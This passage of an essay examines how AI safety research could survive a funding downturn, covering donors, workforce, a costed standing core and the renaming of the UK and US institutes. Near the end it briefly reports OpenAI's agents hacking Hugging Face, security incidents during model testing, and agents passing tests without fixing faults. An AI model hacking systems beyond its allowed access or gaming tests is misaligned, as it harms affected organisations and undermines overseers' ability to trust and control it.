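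Freeman and Van Reenen explained the problem using an economic model of factory investment. A company that wants more machines buys them quickly, then stops when it has enough. Young scientists are the equivalent of new machines in research, and a field needs far fewer new ones each year once it has finished expanding. Faster expansion also makes the disruption more costly. If the cost equals the square of the number of groups added in a year, adding ten groups in one year costs 100 units, while adding two a year for five years costs 20.

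In 1983 British AI had too few experienced researchers for the money on offer, and by 1987 research teams were breaking up while they waited to hear what would follow Alvey. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not have the same shortage of researchers, because biomedicine was already a very large field and could recruit many postdoctoral researchers from abroad. Even so, it could not stop growing without seriously damaging careers.

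Freeman and Van Reenen recommended steady growth towards a chosen share of national income. They also suggested adding a small sum to each grant for universities to save and use to support researchers when spending levelled off. Alvey's planners had made no comparable provision.

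## How AI safety programmes could stay ready to expand

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. In December 2026, both the field and the AI industry have more money than ever before. Fortune reported in October that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year. A downturn is therefore only a possibility, but funders can prepare for one most easily while they have money to spare.

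### Money and people in 2026

Private donors provide most of the independent funding. The largest is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August.

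The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the online grant platform Manifund updates regularly, estimates how much each major funder gives, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
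| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The totals are rough. Coefficient Giving also supports smaller funders, so some money is counted twice, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants in this area by November. Even so, giving has probably grown about threefold in a year.

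The money is also more concentrated than the list of names suggests. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the expected total, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and contributing to Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform. If he lost money or interest, all three would have less funding. Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that they provided over $200 million that year across all its causes.

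The field's workforce has grown more slowly than its funding. In 2025 it had roughly 1,100 full-time workers by one estimate, about 600 of them in technical research and the rest in policy and other work. That was up from about 400 in 2022, a growth rate of some 40 per cent a year, which would bring the total to about 1,500 in 2026. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own work is limited mainly by a shortage of staff. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that everyone in the AI companies' safety teams might fit on one transatlantic flight.

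### Two kinds of downturn

If AI as a whole lost money, companies would cut their safety teams along with other staff. Donors who own shares in AI companies would have less to give, and the OpenAI Foundation would be especially exposed. But engineers and computing would become cheaper, so a funder with cash could hire people it cannot afford now. The best protection would be a reserve that does not depend on the price of technology shares.

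Alternatively, AI could thrive while donors and governments lose interest in safety. British AI had a similar problem in the 1970s, when it lost its standing while computing in general kept growing. Safety researchers could easily find other work in AI, and their technical skills would stay current. But safety programmes would have to compete with company salaries to keep them or hire them back. Long contracts and legal duties would be more useful than a cash reserve, which would help only if its owner still cared about safety.

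### What to keep, and what it costs

Experienced supervisors are the hardest people to replace. Edinburgh's AI department grew quickly under Alvey from only four academic staff. Long grants are a simple way to keep such people employed. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Both grants are shorter than many doctorates. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to a safety fund over three to seven years, according to Manifund.

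An organisation with several funders is better protected if one of them withdraws. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how one research organisation raised money from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. It would be less protected if Dustin Moskovitz withdrew, because he funds Coefficient Giving and in 2026 also became a second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

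Tests, data and software need staff to maintain them as well as storage, since a test loses its value once every new model passes it. Continuous testing also lets a programme track changes over time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the best openly available models had the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Without the earlier tests, the institute could not have known that the gap was narrowing.

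Publishing the methods would let others continue the work if one institute lost its funding. As of April 2026, Britain planned to publish best practice for evaluating models in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). By contrast, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the British institute's American counterpart as tiny and said it had stopped publishing its research.

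Costed proposals are much cheaper to maintain. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that his team had reviewed over 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 very promising, but needed another £13–17 million to fund them. The project eventually awarded £27 million to about 60 applicants, an average of £450,000 each.

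That leaves perhaps 40 good proposals, worth about £18 million at the same average. If applicants spent two days updating each one and a reviewer spent a day checking it, the whole list would take 120 working days, or about half a year of one person's time. The money could then go out within weeks of a decision.

The project's own plans show how quickly a list can go out of date. When the government announced the grants in February 2026, it expected to open a second round (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). In March, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the likely date. Later, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

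Proposals to a private fund can stay under consideration after the fund closes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported individual researchers and small projects since 2017, closed in August 2026. According to Manifund, its live applications moved into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so applicants did not have to start again.

Experienced officials can help a government act on such plans. Nate Burnikell, the British institute's chief strategy officer, worked on safety in the 2023 taskforce that became the institute, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The government also kept Jade Leung's experience through a change of prime minister. Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister. Under his successor, Andy Burnham, she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI taskforce, according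 to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Private money can also draw such people out of government. The institute lost its chief scientist, Irving, who now leads Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* argued that the field had no large organisation devoted to theory and that the founders could attract leading theorists. Although Irving's departure was a loss for the institute, the founders' work may well help the field more than another government post would.

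The American centre has been much less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but experienced staff could still leave.

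Agreements with partners take mainly staff time and can be valuable. The chip maker Nvidia, for example, promised computing valued at $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. But voluntary promises can fail when a programme most needs them. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. Alvey made partners settle who would own and use their results before it paid them. A safety programme could similarly ask companies to agree in advance when it may test their models and what records they will supply after an accident.

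Training is useful in a downturn if people can take their skills elsewhere and later return. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches engineering skills that AI companies also need. It received a grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers people grants to move into safety work full time. These usually start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000.

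If AI safety alone lost support, ARENA's graduates could find work in industry, but in a general AI slump they might compete with thousands of laid-off engineers. People with a second profession would be more secure. Coefficient Giving has approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Many of them could return to mathematics departments if the money ran out. Robert Kowalski's group at Imperial similarly survived the 1970s on research council grants for logic programming.

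### A budget for a standing core

The budget below is for a small group that could keep these things going through a downturn. The salaries are assumptions. For comparison, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund offers engineers $250,000 to $350,000, and Schmidt Sciences offers fellows in its AI institute $160,000.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---:|
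| Research supervisors | 20 at $300,000 | 6.00 |
| Engineers for tests, data and software | 10 at $300,000 | 3.00 |
| Staff for proposals and agreements | 3 at $150,000 | 0.45 |
| Employment costs and offices | 40 per cent of pay | 3.78 |
| Computing | Fixed allowance | 3.00 |
| Training | One programme the size of ARENA's grant | 1.00 |
| Former researchers | 30 people, two weeks each, at $10,000 | 0.30 |
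| Total | | 17.53 |

At these prices the core would cost about $88 million over five years, before inflation. British AI was out of favour for almost ten years, and funding the core for that long would take a reserve of about $175 million, slightly more than Resolution's grant.

Pay is the most uncertain cost. If AI companies were still booming and the core had to pay its researchers and engineers twice as much, the annual cost would rise to about $30 million. In a general AI slump it might be less than $17 million, because salaries would be lower and computing cheaper.

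The smallest item, two weeks of paid work a year for the 30 former researchers, could make the most difference. It would keep them familiar with the tests and research questions, although some would still prefer their new jobs when funding returned. At the training rate in the earlier example of absorptive capacity, a core of 20 people able to run projects could grow to 60 in four years. If all 30 former researchers came back as supervisors, the core would start at 50 and could reach 150 in the same time.

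A core of this size could not replace a field of more than 1,000 people, and its members would inevitably favour some subjects over others. It would be safer to spread them across several universities, independent laboratories and government bodies, even if this meant paying for more offices and administration. Much of Britain's experience in robotics and machine learning was in Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh when it lost its support.

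### What changed when the institutes changed their names

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The new names made the work more acceptable to the governments of the day, as the term "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS) had done for AI in the Alvey Programme.

In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would deal with elsewhere. He gave it a new team on criminal misuse and told it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models. It kept its work on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Kyle also wrote that some risks might come from the models themselves, so the new name did not limit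 the institute to studying human attackers.

The institute's next steps support this. It launched the Alignment Project that summer, and in October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute continued to support alignment research under a name that emphasised security. This does not prove the name helped, because AI systems were also becoming much more capable and worrying more people.

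The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome.

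Much of the basic work remained. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was still supposed to test models under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new list of tasks did not mention models that might act against their developers' wishes. But it later joined AI Forge, a DARPA and National Science Foundation programme that funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems through one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

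By October 2026 the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. It also had no permanent leader. These problems probably weakened it as a place to keep expertise more than either change of name did.

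### What might bring the money back

Fear of Japan helped revive AI in the 1980s because it gave governments a reason to build better computers. Rivalry may have the opposite effect on safety, since a government that fears falling behind has a reason to remove anything that slows its companies. Rivalry can still support some safety work. The American centre's new tasks included looking for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' models, which takes skills that are also useful for testing American models. But a government could pay for those tests without supporting research on whether its own companies' models will remain under control.

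An accident would give governments a more direct reason to spend on safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported Britain's new spending in October 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had increased pressure on governments to act. The Treasury's announcement referred more generally to cyber, biological and emerging AI threats, so the incidents may have been only one reason for the money.

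The spending shows that an alarm can bring more money to some subjects than to others. The Treasury gave the AI Security Institute £120 million, biological defence £165 million and two cyber defence projects £130 million. The money for biological defence is very unlikely to have been a response to those incidents. A laboratory seeking money for long-term alignment theory would have had a weaker claim on most of this package than one that could find weaknesses in software.

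Accidents also create work that cannot wait for a new research programme. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Investigators need experience, access to company records and permission to publish, which are easier to arrange before an accident. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A group could contribute within that time if it already had evidence and costed plans, but probably not if it had to recruit staff first.

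Britain set up its original institute without a rival or an accident to prompt it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute that November. This suggests that trusted experts can persuade a government to act, but these experts ran some of the world's leading AI companies. Safety researchers would find it harder to get such a meeting in a downturn.

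### Who would choose the research

Funders can distort the field they sustain. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and the project supports research that could lead to criticism of OpenAI's products. There is no evidence that OpenAI influenced the choice of grants, but researchers who hope for more of its money might avoid some subjects.

Some funders try to prevent such conflicts. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, the shares go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

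Donors who are independent of companies still have their own preferences. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to spend $2–4 million on the "Freedom" part of its main 2026 round but recommended $31 million. The head of the company that runs the fund said the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go ahead. Having several donors with different views would offer some protection, and so would giving researchers time of their own, as Bernard Meltzer did for Kowalski at Edinburgh.

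Even well-meaning funders may back the wrong subjects because they notice new ideas late. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, found that money and researchers' attention rarely moved together, and one tended to follow the other by years. This result depends on which events the study included, but it is another reason not to let a single funder decide what a standing core should preserve.

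### The cost of waiting

Money held in reserve cannot pay for research today. If AI systems become powerful enough to transform society within the next few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks possible, a fund meant for a downturn in the 2030s might come too late. Coefficient Giving also argues that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

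This is a strong argument against saving most of the money, but a much weaker one against saving a little. Funders could adopt Freeman and Van Reenen's idea of a small addition to each grant. Five per cent of the safety funding expected in 2026 would be about $93 million, enough to pay for the standing core for five years. Funders could also make existing grants last longer, which would support research now and protect the same teams later, but funders would lose some freedom to move money to better ideas.

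### Could AI systems replace the researchers?

A standing core would be less important if AI systems could do the work. AI agents already write software, which is a large part of technical safety research. Coefficient Giving cites the rise of these agents as one reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Agents are likely to help most where software can measure success, for instance by counting how often a model agrees to harmful requests before and after a change in its training.

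Deciding which problems deserve attention is harder to hand over to a model, because nobody yet knows which proposals will prove most useful. A funder could test a model by asking it to choose the better of two proposals that experts had already compared. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project would provide plenty of proposals for the test, if the applicants agreed.

Such a test would have to be large. With only 100 pairs, a model that guessed every answer could easily score between 40 and 60 per cent, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Even a high score would show only that the model agreed with the experts, who may be wrong.

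Capable agents would probably change the core's budget rather than make it unnecessary. They could do some of the engineers' work, and a funder could add more of them in days by paying for computing, whereas training new researchers takes years. The core might then need fewer engineers and several times its $3 million computing allowance. It would still need supervisors to choose the problems, check whether the tests measured the right things and notice when an agent had passed a test without fixing the fault. It might need more supervisors than before, because there would be many more results to check.
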